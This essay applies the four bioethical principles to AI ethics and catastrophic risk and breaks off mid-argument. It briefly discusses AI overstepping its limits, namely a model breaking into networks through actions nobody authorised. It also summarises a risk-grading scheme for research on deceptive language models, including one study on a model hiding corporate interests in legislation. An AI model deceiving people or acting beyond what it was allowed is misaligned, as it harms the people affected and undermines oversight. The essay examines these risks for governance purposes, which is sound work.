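# Bioethical principles, advanced AI and a shared moral language for averting catastrophe

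## What bioethics is and what its four principles say

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine, in research on living things and, in the broadest sense, in all of humanity's dealings with the biological world. Its best-known method, principlism, is based on four principles: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence (not doing harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. According to the encyclopedia entry *Principlism*, the name began as an insult and was then adopted by the method's defenders. Writers on the ethics of artificial intelligence later borrowed the four principles and added a fifth.

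A principle in this sense is more general than a rule such as "get written consent before surgery" and less ambitious than a moral theory. Consequentialists think the right act is the one with the best results, while Kantians think we must treat people as ends and never merely as means. They may never agree about morality as a whole, but principlists hope that both can accept the same four principles when deciding how to treat a patient.

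### Two beginnings

Kellis (2025) writes in *Existential Health Care Ethics* that Fritz Jahr seems to have coined the word "bioethics" in German in 1927, but the field as people now know it had two beginnings, both in 1970.

Van Rensselaer Potter, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin and one of the founders of bioethics, worried about whether mankind would survive. In *Bioethics, the Science of Survival*, Potter (1970) complained that philosophers had studied ethics as one of the humanities, apart from biological facts, even though ecology determines which ways of living can continue. He wanted a land ethic, a population ethic, a consumption ethic and an international ethic, among others, and he proposed a single test for any system of values, the survival of the total ecosystem. He thought people lacked "knowledge of how to use knowledge", and he intended bioethics to supply it by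 combining biology with human values.

Bioethics also grew out of what doctors had done in hospitals and laboratories. After the Second World War, judges at Nuremberg tried physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. In Tuskegee, Alabama, US government researchers spent forty years watching syphilis run its course in Black men. Trujillo recounts in *Principlism in Biomedical Ethics* that the experimenters actively kept the men from treatment and continued for nearly two decades after penicillin became available. The profession's own conscience failed to stop the study. Doctors and scientists who reviewed it internally agreed that it should continue, and it ended only after pressure from the press.

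The word "bioethics" came to refer to this medical version. *Van Rensselaer Potter*, an intellectual memoir of the man, suggests one reason: people came to identify the word with the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University, which was much closer to power in Washington than Potter was in Wisconsin. He later called his own project "global bioethics" to keep the two apart. The four principles come from the Georgetown side and were written with patients and research subjects in mind, not the survival of the species.

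### From three principles to four

In July 1974 the US National Research Act created a commission to identify the basic principles that should govern research on human beings. Its eleven members included physicians, lawyers, the president of the National Council of Negro Women and a professor of Christian ethics. They met monthly for nearly four years, and named their report after the Belmont Conference Center, where they spent four days in February 1976. The Belmont Report is dated 18 April 1979 and is still on the website of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), under the title *Read the Belmont Report*.

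Why principles, when the world already had codes? The commissioners' answer was that codes consist of rules, and that rules often fail to cover complex situations, sometimes conflict, and are hard to interpret. Broader principles give people something from which to write rules, and against which to criticise them. The commissioners chose three:

- Respect for persons, which means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to.
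- Beneficence, which they split into two rules: do no harm, and maximise possible benefits while minimising possible harms.
- Justice, which concerns who gets the benefits of research and who bears its burdens. Tuskegee was one of their examples, since syphilis was by no means confined to poor rural Black men.

Each principle led to a practice: informed consent, the assessment of risks and benefits, and the fair selection of subjects. The commissioners claimed only that their principles were "generally accepted in our cultural tradition", and they warned that the principles would not settle every case beyond dispute. They left policy on social experimentation to a successor body because they thought its problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioral research.

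Meanwhile Tom Beauchamp and James Childress were writing a book at Georgetown. They describe its origins in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics: Marking Its Fortieth Anniversary*. In the mid-1970s they taught ethical theory together to doctors, nurses and policy experts. Beauchamp leaned towards consequentialism. Childress favoured rule deontology, the view that acting rightly means following moral rules whose force does not come from good results alone. They found that they could both support the same set of principles, although the accepted view was that one had to choose between such theories. They also agreed that nobody could convincingly rank those principles in advance. This is some evidence that people can share principles without sharing a theory, but it comes from only two people, both of whom had studied religion at Yale in the 1960s.

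The first edition of Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* is dated 1979, and the eighth came out in 2019. The book resembles the Belmont Report because Beauchamp was drafting that report during the same years and Childress wrote a paper for the commission. It has four principles where the commission had three, chiefly because it separates not harming from helping. In *Medical ethics*, a summary of the approach for *BMJ* readers, Raanan Gillon (1994) gives a good reason for the separation, which is that we must avoid harming everyone, including the many people we have no duty to help. Since the fourth edition, Beauchamp and Childress have added that the principles derive from a common morality, which all morally committed people are supposed to share.

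### What each principle asks

Respect for autonomy is the duty to let people decide for themselves, with adequate information and without controlling influence. McCormick's *Principles of Bioethics*, a University of Washington teaching text, takes this to mean that the patient can act intentionally, with understanding, and free of influences that would undermine a voluntary choice. The duty requires doctors to obtain informed consent, keep confidences and avoid deceiving patients. Gillon defines it as respecting a person's autonomy only as far as that is compatible with equal respect for the autonomy of everyone the choice may affect. The duty can support opposite decisions even when only one person's autonomy is at stake. The Belmont commissioners gave the example of prisoners who volunteer for an experiment. Turning them away denies them a choice that other people have, but prison may have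 subtly coerced them into volunteering.

Non-maleficence is the duty not to cause harm or impose an unjustified risk of it. It permits justified risks, such as those a surgeon takes in operating. Judging a risk requires considering both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and the commissioners noted that people often don't distinguish the two when they call a risk "small" or "high".

Beneficence is the duty to benefit others, including by preventing and removing harm, and to weigh benefits against risks and costs. In bioethics this is an obligation, whereas in ordinary speech good works are described as optional. It is a narrower obligation than non-maleficence because, as McCormick points out, a doctor may choose whom to take on as a patient but may not injure anyone.

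Justice is the duty to distribute benefits, risks and a say in decisions fairly. It leaves more undecided than the other three principles because people have long disagreed about what counts as fair. The commissioners listed five formulas (an equal share for each, or shares by need, effort, contribution to society or merit) and endorsed none of them over the others. Gillon divides justice into the fair distribution of scarce resources, respect for people's rights, and respect for morally acceptable laws. He remarks that we are no closer to agreeing on the criteria for treating people as equals than people were in Aristotle's day.

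All four principles are prima facie duties, a term from the philosopher W. D. Ross. A prima facie duty binds unless it conflicts with another duty that is weightier in the circumstances, so no principle automatically outranks the others. McCormick gives the example of an inflamed appendix. Surgery and anaesthesia carry some danger, so the duty not to harm counts against operating, but a burst appendix is far more dangerous, so the surgeon operates. Some critics read Beauchamp and Childress as American individualists who let autonomy override everything else. The pair reply that they have always accepted forcible quarantine when an infection threatens the public, and breaking a patient's confidence when it would protect an innocent person from a threat.

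### One case, worked through

People get from the four broad principles to a decision through specification and balancing. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) defines specification as adding content to a general principle, and balancing as settling how much weight each principle has when the principles conflict.

McCormick's case concerns a Jehovah's Witness who will die without a blood transfusion but whose faith forbids one. Suppose she is an adult, awake and clear-headed. Before weighing the principles, the doctor has to establish whether she understands that refusal probably means death, whether the decision is her own or a relative is making it for her, and whether a treatment without blood would work.

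The next step is to consider the prima facie duties. Respect for autonomy is a reason to honour the patient's refusal of blood. Beneficence is a reason to give it, and non-maleficence seems to be one too if standing by while she dies counts as harming her. Justice has little bearing as long as blood is not scarce.

At this level the principles conflict, so the doctor specifies them by adding who, what, when and how. "Respect autonomy" becomes, roughly, a duty not to give blood to an adult who can make the decision, knows the likely result, and refuses without pressure from others. "Do good" becomes a duty to offer the most effective treatment, explain it honestly, and provide every alternative the patient will accept. This removes part of the conflict, because a duty to offer blood is compatible with a duty not to force it on her. Non-maleficence needs specifying too. McCormick reports that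 some ethicists think harm must include harm as the patient understands it. This patient considers a transfusion a spiritual injury, so non-maleficence specified this way counts against giving it rather than for it.

The principles still have to be balanced, because the doctor could save the patient's life but will let her die. McCormick's doctor gives autonomy more weight, citing community practice and the legal protection of religious freedom. One could add that the patient herself bears the consequences of the choice.

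The same principles apply when the facts of the case change. If the patient is ten years old and the parents refuse on the child's behalf, McCormick writes that in the State of Washington there is precedent for asking a juvenile court judge to override them, and that the duties to prevent death and restore health come first. If the patient is unconscious and nobody knows their wishes, doctors presume that a reasonable person would want treatment, and treat.

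Gillon would probably treat the child's case as a question of scope, meaning to whom or what we owe a duty, rather than one of balancing. The parents are choosing for a child whose life is at stake and who cannot yet decide such things alone. On this view, autonomy applied only weakly from the start, rather than being outweighed. The same verdict can be described either way, which suggests that the method is looser than the word "balancing" implies.

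*Principlism's Balancing Act* contains a stronger objection, that neither specification nor balancing can proceed without a view of what is good and bad for human beings, which the four principles do not supply. In the transfusion case, doctor and patient disagree about whether an early death is worse than breaking faith with God, and the word "harm" does not settle the disagreement. McCormick reports a related complaint from the philosopher Bernard Gert and his colleagues, that apart from non-maleficence, the principles are so unspecific that they merely remind people of things to consider. A defender can answer that respect for autonomy exists partly for cases like the transfusion. It gives the decision to the patient, so the doctor needs no theory of the good to know whose view should prevail. This answer works when there is one patient and the consequences fall mostly on her.

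### A common moral language

Gillon made the boldest claim for the four principles in a 1994 article. He argued that people will have no difficulty committing themselves to the principles, whatever their philosophy, politics or religion, and that the principles give health workers from quite different moral cultures "a common moral language". Nearly thirty years later, in a talk for the World Medical Association in Berlin, he still argued that they can provide basic elements of an international and intercultural moral language (Society of Apothecaries, 2023).

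It helps to take this as two claims, since either could be true without the other.

A shared moral language can mean that people share the words: doctors in different countries can all say "autonomy" or "justice", accept that the word names a real duty, and understand one another well enough to argue. Gillon's evidence is that he has not found anyone who seriously argues that they cannot accept one of the principles. His impression has some value because he spent years teaching and defending them, but it is not a survey, and it is easy to agree to a word. Trujillo mentions that a clinic in China may give a diagnosis of terminal cancer to the family first and let them decide whether the patient should know. Philosophers disagree over whether this violates the patient's autonomy or honours the family's, so they may not mean the same thing by the word they share.

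The other claim is that the shared words help people decide. Gillon promises less here than his admirers sometimes do. He says that the approach provides no method for choosing between principles when they conflict, and that people must then fall back on their preferred moral theory or some other approach. He does think people can use the principles as a checklist, so that nobody forgets to ask about fairness, and to find where they disagree. For example, two doctors who quarrel about embryos may both accept that killing people unjustly is wrong but differ over whether an embryo is a person. Gillon thinks that seeing this should stop them from accusing each other of bad faith. It may well do so, though they will still disagree about the embryo.

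### Advanced AI and catastrophic harm

Advanced AI means general-purpose AI systems at or beyond today's frontier, including those that act on their own through software tools. A program that only reads X-rays is not general-purpose. A system acts on its own when it pursues a goal someone has given it by running programs, searching for information or sending messages without a person approving each step.

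Catastrophic harm is harm to very large numbers of people or to civilisation, and existential harm, such as human extinction, is its extreme form. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the existential category more broadly. In the wording Kellis quotes, an existential risk could destroy intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Kellis is wary of that last phrase because people who want to prevent catastrophe for the sake of a future "posthuman" species can sound just like people who want to protect the vulnerable humans alive today. The plainer definition is the safer starting point because people can recognise the death of millions as a catastrophe without holding any view about humanity's potential.

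A catastrophe caused by AI belongs with the subjects on Potter's list, such as population and the ecosystem. But the four principles people now apply to it come from medical bioethics, where a doctor usually knows who the patient is, can describe the risk, and can ask for consent. The first question is therefore what each principle requires when an AI system could do catastrophic harm.

The second question is whether a moral vocabulary shared across cultures can support joint action to prevent such harm. This question raises Gillon's two claims again, on a much larger scale. Governments, companies and publics would have to mean similar enough things by words like "harm" and "justice", and that shared vocabulary would have to make some difference to how they act.

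## How the four principles entered AI ethics, and whether they fit

In the late 2010s, companies, governments and professional bodies published so many lists of ethical principles for AI that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues feared a "market for principles", in which an organisation could choose the list it liked best. They tried to reduce the lists to one, taking most of its principles from bioethics.

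### Forty-seven principles under five headings

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, published the result for a European initiative of the same name, together with 20 policy recommendations. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, then explained the comparison in more detail. They chose six documents that were at most three years old, dealt with AI's effect on society as a whole, and came from reputable organisations of at least national scope:

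- the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute developed with the attendees of a 2017 conference
- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, from the University of Montreal
- the general principles in *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE
- a statement by the European Commission's ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies
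- five principles from the AI committee of the UK House of Lords
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups.

Setting aside items about research practice and the Partnership's internal aims left 47 principles, 18 of them from Asilomar. All 47 fit under the four bioethical principles and an added fifth heading, explicability. Four of the documents cover all five headings, while the Partnership's tenets cover four and the IEEE's principles three.

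Floridi and Cowls call this overlap "impressive and reassuring", but it is less so if the headings are broad enough to cover almost anything. In medicine, for example, keeping a patient's confidences usually comes under respect for autonomy, but Floridi and Cowls put privacy under non-maleficence. Either choice is defensible, so the fact that the principles can be sorted under these headings is only weak evidence that the six groups of drafters agreed about anything specific. Floridi and Cowls concede that the drafters often used similar terms to mean different things.

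### What the headings cover, and where catastrophe appears

Beneficence covers human well-being and the common good. The broadest version is the European group's principle of sustainability, which requires AI to be consistent with securing the basic preconditions for life on Earth and a good environment for future generations. This principle is close to Potter's original test for a system of values.

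Floridi and Cowls discuss non-maleficence under the heading "Privacy, Security and 'Capability Caution'". Capability Caution is an Asilomar principle that advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Under the same heading, they mention Asilomar's warnings about an AI arms race and about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves its own design. These warnings, which take up part of one sentence, are the closest they come to discussing catastrophic harm. Privacy gets more attention, since five of the six documents have a principle about it.

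They also note that the drafters don't make clear whether the people who build AI or the technology itself must avoid doing harm. This ambiguity has practical consequences now that developers also train models to follow written principles.

Autonomy changed in meaning more than the other three principles. In a hospital, it protects a patient's choices from an overbearing doctor. For Floridi and Cowls, it mainly means that humans should choose which decisions to hand over to machines and should be able to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. This protects the pilot's autonomy well, but it takes a further argument to cover the passengers, who never chose to delegate anything.

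Justice includes ending discrimination, sharing the benefits of AI, and protecting solidarity, for example in social insurance systems. Here Floridi and Cowls ask whether humanity is the patient receiving AI as a treatment or the doctor prescribing it. They answer that it depends on which people are meant, because a small fraction of humanity develops the technology while it transforms the lives of almost everyone else.

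Explicability combines intelligibility (how does the system work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?). The argument for adding it is that the other four principles depend on it. People who don't understand a system can't tell whether it is doing good or harm, or make an informed choice about delegating a decision to it. If the system does serious damage, justice requires knowing whom to hold responsible.

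Some critics reply that, at least in medicine, the original four already require all this. Informed consent, for instance, obliges a doctor to explain, so the fifth principle, explicability, might be redundant. That seems right about moral foundations, since explicability matters mostly because of what it makes possible. But a surgeon can normally explain an operation, whereas the workings of an AI system may be opaque even to experts. If one purpose of a list of principles is to stop people forgetting things, as Gillon thought, explicability belongs on the list for AI.

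The five principles spread quickly. Floridi and Cowls report that the European Commission's expert group on AI largely adopted them, and that the group's guidelines then influenced the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which reached 42 countries. But these bodies did not arrive at the same list independently, because Floridi chaired AI4People and sat on the Commission's expert group. The expert group's own list has only four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It omits beneficence, although Floridi and Cowls credit the guidelines with all five.

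### What a larger count found

Six documents are a small sample. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched more widely and found 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. They grouped related terms, counting "safety", "precaution" and "harm" under non-maleficence, and ended up with eleven principles.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% |
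| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71% |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% |
| Beneficence | 41 | 49% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% |
| Trust | 28 | 33% |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% |

No principle appears in all 84 documents. Justice and non-maleficence are common, but fewer than half of the documents mention beneficence or autonomy. Transparency and responsibility, roughly the two halves of explicability, each appear more often than either of those. So by this count, AI ethics resembles bioethics less closely than it did when Floridi and Cowls sorted principles under bioethical headings.

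The counts also contain some repetition. The 84 documents include three reports from the AI Now Institute, two versions of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, and AI4People's synthesis, which Vayena co-wrote.

According to Jobin and colleagues, the drafters mainly used "harm" to mean discrimination, violation of privacy, or bodily harm. Some wrote about cyberwarfare and malicious hacking, and a few about damage to infrastructure or the risk that technology will outpace regulation. Mass death is not among the kinds of harm in the review. People can therefore agree that AI should "do no harm" without agreeing on anything about catastrophe.

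The sample is also skewed towards the United States and Europe, with 20 documents from the United States, 14 from the United Kingdom, and 19 from the European Union's institutions and other member states. African and South American countries are represented only through international organisations, and the list has no Chinese issuer. Jobin and colleagues warn that richer countries are shaping the debate at the expense of local knowledge and cultural pluralism.

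More governments have since endorsed AI principles. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) describes UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 member states adopted. The recommendation's ten principles include "Proportionality and Do No Harm". *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) lists Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay among the countries that adhere to the OECD principles without being members. These endorsements are stronger evidence that the wording has spread than that governments agree on its meaning, since a government can adhere to a text that others drafted.

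*Worldwide AI Ethics*, by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024), is the largest of the later reviews listed in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025). It covers 200 documents from 37 countries, dating from 2014 to 2022, according to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*. Corrêa and colleagues found at least 17 recurring principles. Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI* reports that most guidelines endorsed privacy, transparency and accountability, very few endorsed truthfulness or children's rights, and most neither suggested practical methods nor called for binding law. South America, Africa and Oceania were still under-represented.

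The bigger sample doesn't fully solve the coverage problem. It includes only documents available in English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish, which leaves out texts that exist only in Chinese or Arabic, for example. It also stops in 2022, so it provides little evidence of what people think of today's general-purpose systems.

A smaller recent count found a similar pattern in Europe. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) found 127 mentions of transparency in the EU's AI ethics guidelines and AI Act, compared with 42 of social benefit. The paper's seven categories include human oversight but have no separate heading for avoiding harm.

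### Mittelstadt's argument, premise by premise

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that even if everyone agreed on the principles, this might change little. He argued that principles have influenced medicine because medicine has four things that AI development lacks. The comparison is now seven years old, and each premise is worth checking again.

Doctors and patients both want the patient to be well, at least at some fundamental level. Professional codes and regulation back this with a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and a company's fiduciary duties are mainly to its shareholders. In AI development, choosing between principles therefore becomes a competition between interests.

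This premise mostly still holds. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026), the Act bans companies from selling or deploying systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban limits what a company may do to people, but it doesn't require the company to put them first. A law that requires audits has the same limitation, because an auditor can confirm that a company kept its promises even if those promises mainly served its shareholders. Mittelstadt wrote that the principled approach could count as a success if it produced a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties to users and data subjects, and the ban on deception does not meet that standard.

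The premise is weaker for catastrophic harm than for harms such as unfair loan decisions, because developers and shareholders would be among the victims of a large enough catastrophe. But sharing the danger doesn't guarantee that companies will agree on what to do, because a company that expects its rivals to build a dangerous system anyway may conclude that it should build one first.

**Medicine has a professional history.** Doctors have spent centuries working out what a good doctor does, and have revised their standards after abuses such as the Nazi medical experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study. Mittelstadt finds no comparable account of a good AI developer. Most software engineers don't need a licence, they have no well-defined legal standard of care, and they may never see the people their decisions affect.

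Safety frameworks are probably the closest thing AI has to an early standard of care. In them, a developer states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. That is much more specific than "do no harm". But unlike a doctor, who can't change the standard a medical board judges her by, a company can rewrite its own framework.

Medicine has tested ways of turning principles into practice, mainly ethics committees, hospital policies and precedents. Mittelstadt points out that clinicians rarely cite the high-level principles when making decisions. He also points out that agreeing on a principle doesn't mean agreeing on the rules derived from it, because every step from "be fair" to a technical requirement involves a further moral choice that needs its own justification.

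Methods for putting AI ethics principles into practice now exist, but they are not proven. *From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) proposes a three-step procedure for military AI, in which an independent ethics board decides how to model the system's life cycle and then interprets the principles for it.

*Ethics by Configuration* (2026) adds some evidence from everyday programming. It examined 40,079 configuration files for coding agents, AI systems that write and change software for a programmer, and found that 39.4% contained at least one ethics-related statement. Coverage was narrow, with a median of two principles among the repositories that had any such file. Such statements were less common in hooks (scripts that run automatically), at 22.2%, and in settings files, at 12.7%, so programmers seem to put ethics into written guidance more often than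 into mechanisms that enforce it. Mittelstadt's premise was that AI lacked proven methods. These files show that some principles now reach working programmers, but not that the agents behave better as a result.

**Medicine has legal and professional accountability.** A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose her licence, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional association can keep working. This difference matters because, according to a meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites, a code of ethics makes no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless the organisation builds it into its culture and actively enforces it.

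Accountability is probably where things have changed most. Mittelstadt thought that stronger accountability was unlikely in the near term, but the EU passed its AI Act five years later. Audit laws can add regular outside scrutiny, and an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with access to its systems, could learn things that an occasional audit would miss. But accountability also requires the power to act on problems once they are found. If the evaluator is there by invitation and has no legal power to stop or punish anything, the company can ignore the findings or withdraw the invitation. Starace and colleagues also point out a gap in the Act, which exempts research and development before a system reaches the market. This matters because a dangerous system could do harm before it is sold.

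The argument also depends on all four supports mattering, an assumption Mittelstadt doesn't examine closely. Tuskegee suggests that some matter much more than others. The doctors there belonged to an old profession with a common aim, but it took the press to end the study and Congress to order new principles. If that history is a guide, accountability to outsiders matters more than the sense of belonging to a profession. This is fairly good news for AI governance, since a legislature can create outside accountability much faster than an industry can develop a professional tradition like medicine's, which took centuries.

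### A defence of principles

Defenders of principles reply that Mittelstadt judges the start of a process as though it were the end. People have to state a principle such as "do no harm" before they can argue about what it means for a painful treatment, and they need that argument before they can write a rule. Turning a principle into a rule means defining its terms, finding the situations where it applies, writing guidance for each one, and deciding who will enforce it. Defenders would therefore expect a field with new principles to have few tested practices.

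The defenders add that principles influence how people behave where no rule applies, and how well they follow the rules they have. Doctors used to assume that they knew best. A doctor who still thinks so will just get the patient's signature on the consent form, while one who cares about autonomy will check that the patient has understood it. Principles of fairness and transparency might similarly change the habits of programmers who are used to caring about speed and scale.

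The two sides are closer than they first appear. Mittelstadt's title says that principles *alone* are not enough, and the defenders also want binding regulation.

Timing is a harder problem for the defence. Medical ethics improved after disasters from which medicine as a whole recovered, and people learned from each one which rules they had been missing. An existential disaster would leave nobody to write better rules, so anyone who hopes that principles for AI will mature in the same way has to explain how they can do so without the disaster.

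### Principles that support both sides

Neither the five principles nor the longer lists are ranked by priority. Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which principles should come first or how to resolve conflicts between them. In one of their examples, a developer may need larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, but respect for privacy and autonomy requires giving individuals more control over their data.

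The problem is more serious when the stakes are high. A company whose model is unusually good at finding security flaws in software could release it to everyone and cite beneficence, because defenders could repair their systems, and justice, because a poor country's hospitals would get the same tool as a rich country's banks. Or it could withhold the model and cite non-maleficence, because criminals would use it too. Explicability is a reason to publish how the model works, which would help both defenders and criminals. An outsider who knew the company's principles still could not predict its decision, or show afterwards that the company had broken them.

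The lack of a ranking need not defeat the approach. Medicine has none either, and a strict one would often be worse. If non-maleficence always came first and any risk of harm counted against an action, surgeons could not operate. The important difference between medicine and AI is who resolves conflicts between the principles. When parents refuse a transfusion for their child, a doctor can ask a judge to decide, and the judge gains nothing from either answer. In the example above, the company interprets and balances the principles itself, and it also collects the revenue.

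One remedy is to decide in advance, for a particular kind of case, what will count and how much.

### Grading research on deceptive AI

Starace and colleagues attempt this for research on AI systems that deceive. Such research can help people deceive as well as detect deception. They base their approach on biosafety levels, under which laboratories take precautions according to what a microbe can do rather than what the researcher intends. They score each project from 1 to 4 on five dimensions.

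| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the five principles misuse would compromise | None meaningfully | All five |
| Severity of harm | Minimal inconvenience | Critical or cascading harm |
| Reversibility | Immediate correction | Irreversible |
| Scale | Individuals | Society, or many platforms |
| Vulnerability of those affected | No targeting | Exploitation of vulnerable people |

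The highest score sets the level of the whole project:

level = max(principles, severity, reversibility, scale, vulnerability)

One study in their sample scored 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2. The average is 2, but the study goes to level 3 because its worst score is 3. At that level, its researchers would have to develop ways to detect and mitigate the deception alongside the deceptive capability, and get an external review before publishing. Level 4 adds third-party security audits and notice to a government or regulator, but no level forbids the research outright.

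This is specification in the bioethical sense, because it sets out who must do what, and when. It also leaves less room for convenient balancing. A researcher can't offset irreversible harm with a low score for scale, or lower the level by pointing to good intentions. One study in the sample, on how a language model could hide corporate interests in legislation, was placed at level 4 despite its defensive purpose. Starace and colleagues reason that people who later use a published method are not bound by the intentions of the person who published it.

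The five principles play only a small part in the scoring, however. Starace and colleagues derive all five dimensions from them, but only one dimension refers to the principles directly, and it counts how many the research compromises. Research that compromised only non-maleficence but could kill a great many people would score lower on that dimension than research that slightly compromised all five principles. The severity score catches the lethal case, but severity is a familiar idea from risk assessment and doesn't depend on AI4People.

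Severity here also leaves out the likelihood of harm, whereas the Belmont commissioners wanted people to consider both. This makes the scheme cautious, and it may put some fairly harmless research at too high a level. Starace and colleagues accept that possibility because they think underrating a concentrated risk would be harder to correct.

There is little evidence so far that the scheme works. They tested it on eight published studies and on their own research programme, and did all the scoring themselves. Several scores depend on qualitative judgement, so independent reviewers might well disagree with them. Adoption would be voluntary, so the scheme wouldn't provide the outside enforcement that Mittelstadt thought AI ethics lacked.

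## Avoiding harm and doing good when the harm could be catastrophic

A company deciding whether to release a powerful model has to consider how likely a harm is, which Starace and colleagues' severity score leaves out. Almost any capable model could conceivably contribute to some disaster, so a company with a duty to avoid every possible harm could release almost none of them. If its duty covered only harms that were certain to happen, it could release them all.

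### Harm and the risk of harm

A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done something wrong. Non-maleficence covers his case because it includes a duty not to impose unjustified risk. Philosophers disagree about why imposing such a risk is wrong. Some think that exposure to a risk is itself a kind of harm, since it makes people less secure even if nothing happens to them. Others think the driver harmed nobody but violated a claim that other road users had against him. Either way, the fact that nobody was injured doesn't excuse the driver, and it wouldn't excuse a company that released a dangerous model.

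"Unjustified" is the difficult word, because a sober driver imposes some risk too. People can justify ordinary driving by saying that the chance of killing someone on any one trip is tiny. They can say that the expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, is small compared with the benefit. Or they can say that most people at risk also drive or ride, so they impose similar risks and share the benefits. For driving, these justifications agree, but for a catastrophe they can come apart. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people would pass almost any limit on probability alone, yet its expected toll is 8,000 deaths. And if a few companies create the risk while everyone else merely bears it, nobody can appeal to a fair exchange. (Whether anyone could authorise such a risk on everyone's behalf is a question of consent.)

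Most people also think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Other things being equal, pushing someone into a river is worse than failing to pull him out. This partly explains why Gillon thought we must avoid harming anyone but need to help only some people.

AI makes it harder to draw the line between doing harm and failing to prevent it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model that is very good at breaking into computers could cause severe harm if a malicious person used it or if it took actions that nobody authorised. If a model breaks into a hospital's network on its own, the company that built and ran it seems close to having done the harm itself. If a criminal uses the model to break in, the criminal does the harm and the company has enabled it. Enabling harm is worse than standing by, just as a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man shouting threats does more wrong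 than a bystander who doesn't intervene. How much worse seems to depend on what the company could foresee and on whether the criminal could easily have found the same tool elsewhere.

The distinction gives some support to caution, because releasing a dangerous system risks causing deaths, while holding back a useful one allows deaths that the system might have prevented. But this reasoning applies only to a company holding back its own product. A government that forbids the release is more like someone who blocks a rescuer on the riverbank, and many people would call that doing harm.

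Intentions matter less here than they do in medicine. Under the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes cause a harm that she foresees but doesn't intend. The act must not be wrong in itself, the harm must not be her means to the good result, and the good must be important enough to justify the harm. The usual example is a doctor who gives a dying patient morphine for pain, knowing that it may shorten his life. AI developers don't intend a catastrophe and don't need one to achieve their aims, so they easily meet the conditions about intention. Only the last condition can rule out their work, and applying it means weighing goods against harms, which the doctrine might have seemed to avoid.

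Until a developer tests whether its model can break into protected systems, it can honestly say that it didn't foresee the model being used that way. If blame depended only on foresight, developers could best protect themselves from blame by not testing. So any sensible specification of non-maleficence for AI has to include a duty to test for dangerous abilities.

### Risks that many companies create together

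Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies each run an independent 0.3% risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The chance that at least one of them causes it is

1 − (1 − 0.003)^10 ≈ 0.0296

or just under 3%. Each company could call its own contribution small, although the expected toll of that contribution, taken alone, is 24 million lives.

The problem gets worse if the companies are interchangeable. Suppose that whenever one company holds back, a rival builds the same system a month later with the same risk. Then one company's restraint saves hardly anyone. If all that matters is the difference a company's own action makes, each of the ten companies has almost no reason to hold back.

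One answer is that a member of a firing squad doesn't become innocent because the others would have fired anyway. The duty not to kill is different from a duty to minimise the number of killings. This answer deals well with blame but does little for prevention, because if nine companies go ahead, the tenth company's restraint protects nobody. For a jointly created risk, non-maleficence probably has to include a further duty, which is roughly to help set up an arrangement that would lower the total risk, and to do one's part in it if enough others do theirs.

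There is also reason to doubt the factual claim that "someone else will do it." A rival may be a year behind rather than a month, or may be more careful. The company making the claim also usually profits from being believed.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle was designed for risks that nobody can measure properly. Under its weak form, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventing serious or irreversible harm. The Ethics Unwrapped project at the University of Texas traces this form to the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development, which also required the measures to be "cost-effective". The project contrasts it with the later Wingspread Declaration, a strong form of the principle that shifts the burden of proof from the public to whoever wants to carry out a risky activity.

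The weak form rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction but doesn't say how much caution is enough. In AI, it most naturally supports research into the risks. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, argued that disagreement among experts about the dangers at least signals great uncertainty, and that with stakes this high, uncertainty is reason enough to step up such research. The argument doesn't depend on the sceptics being wrong, so even Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton but publicly rejected their warnings, could accept it. In March 2023, Bengio had also signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to the development of more powerful systems. The weak form doesn't settle whether a halt was justified, because people disagree about whether it would be cost-effective.

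The strong form gives more guidance, but it faces an objection associated with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. For AI, it goes roughly like this:

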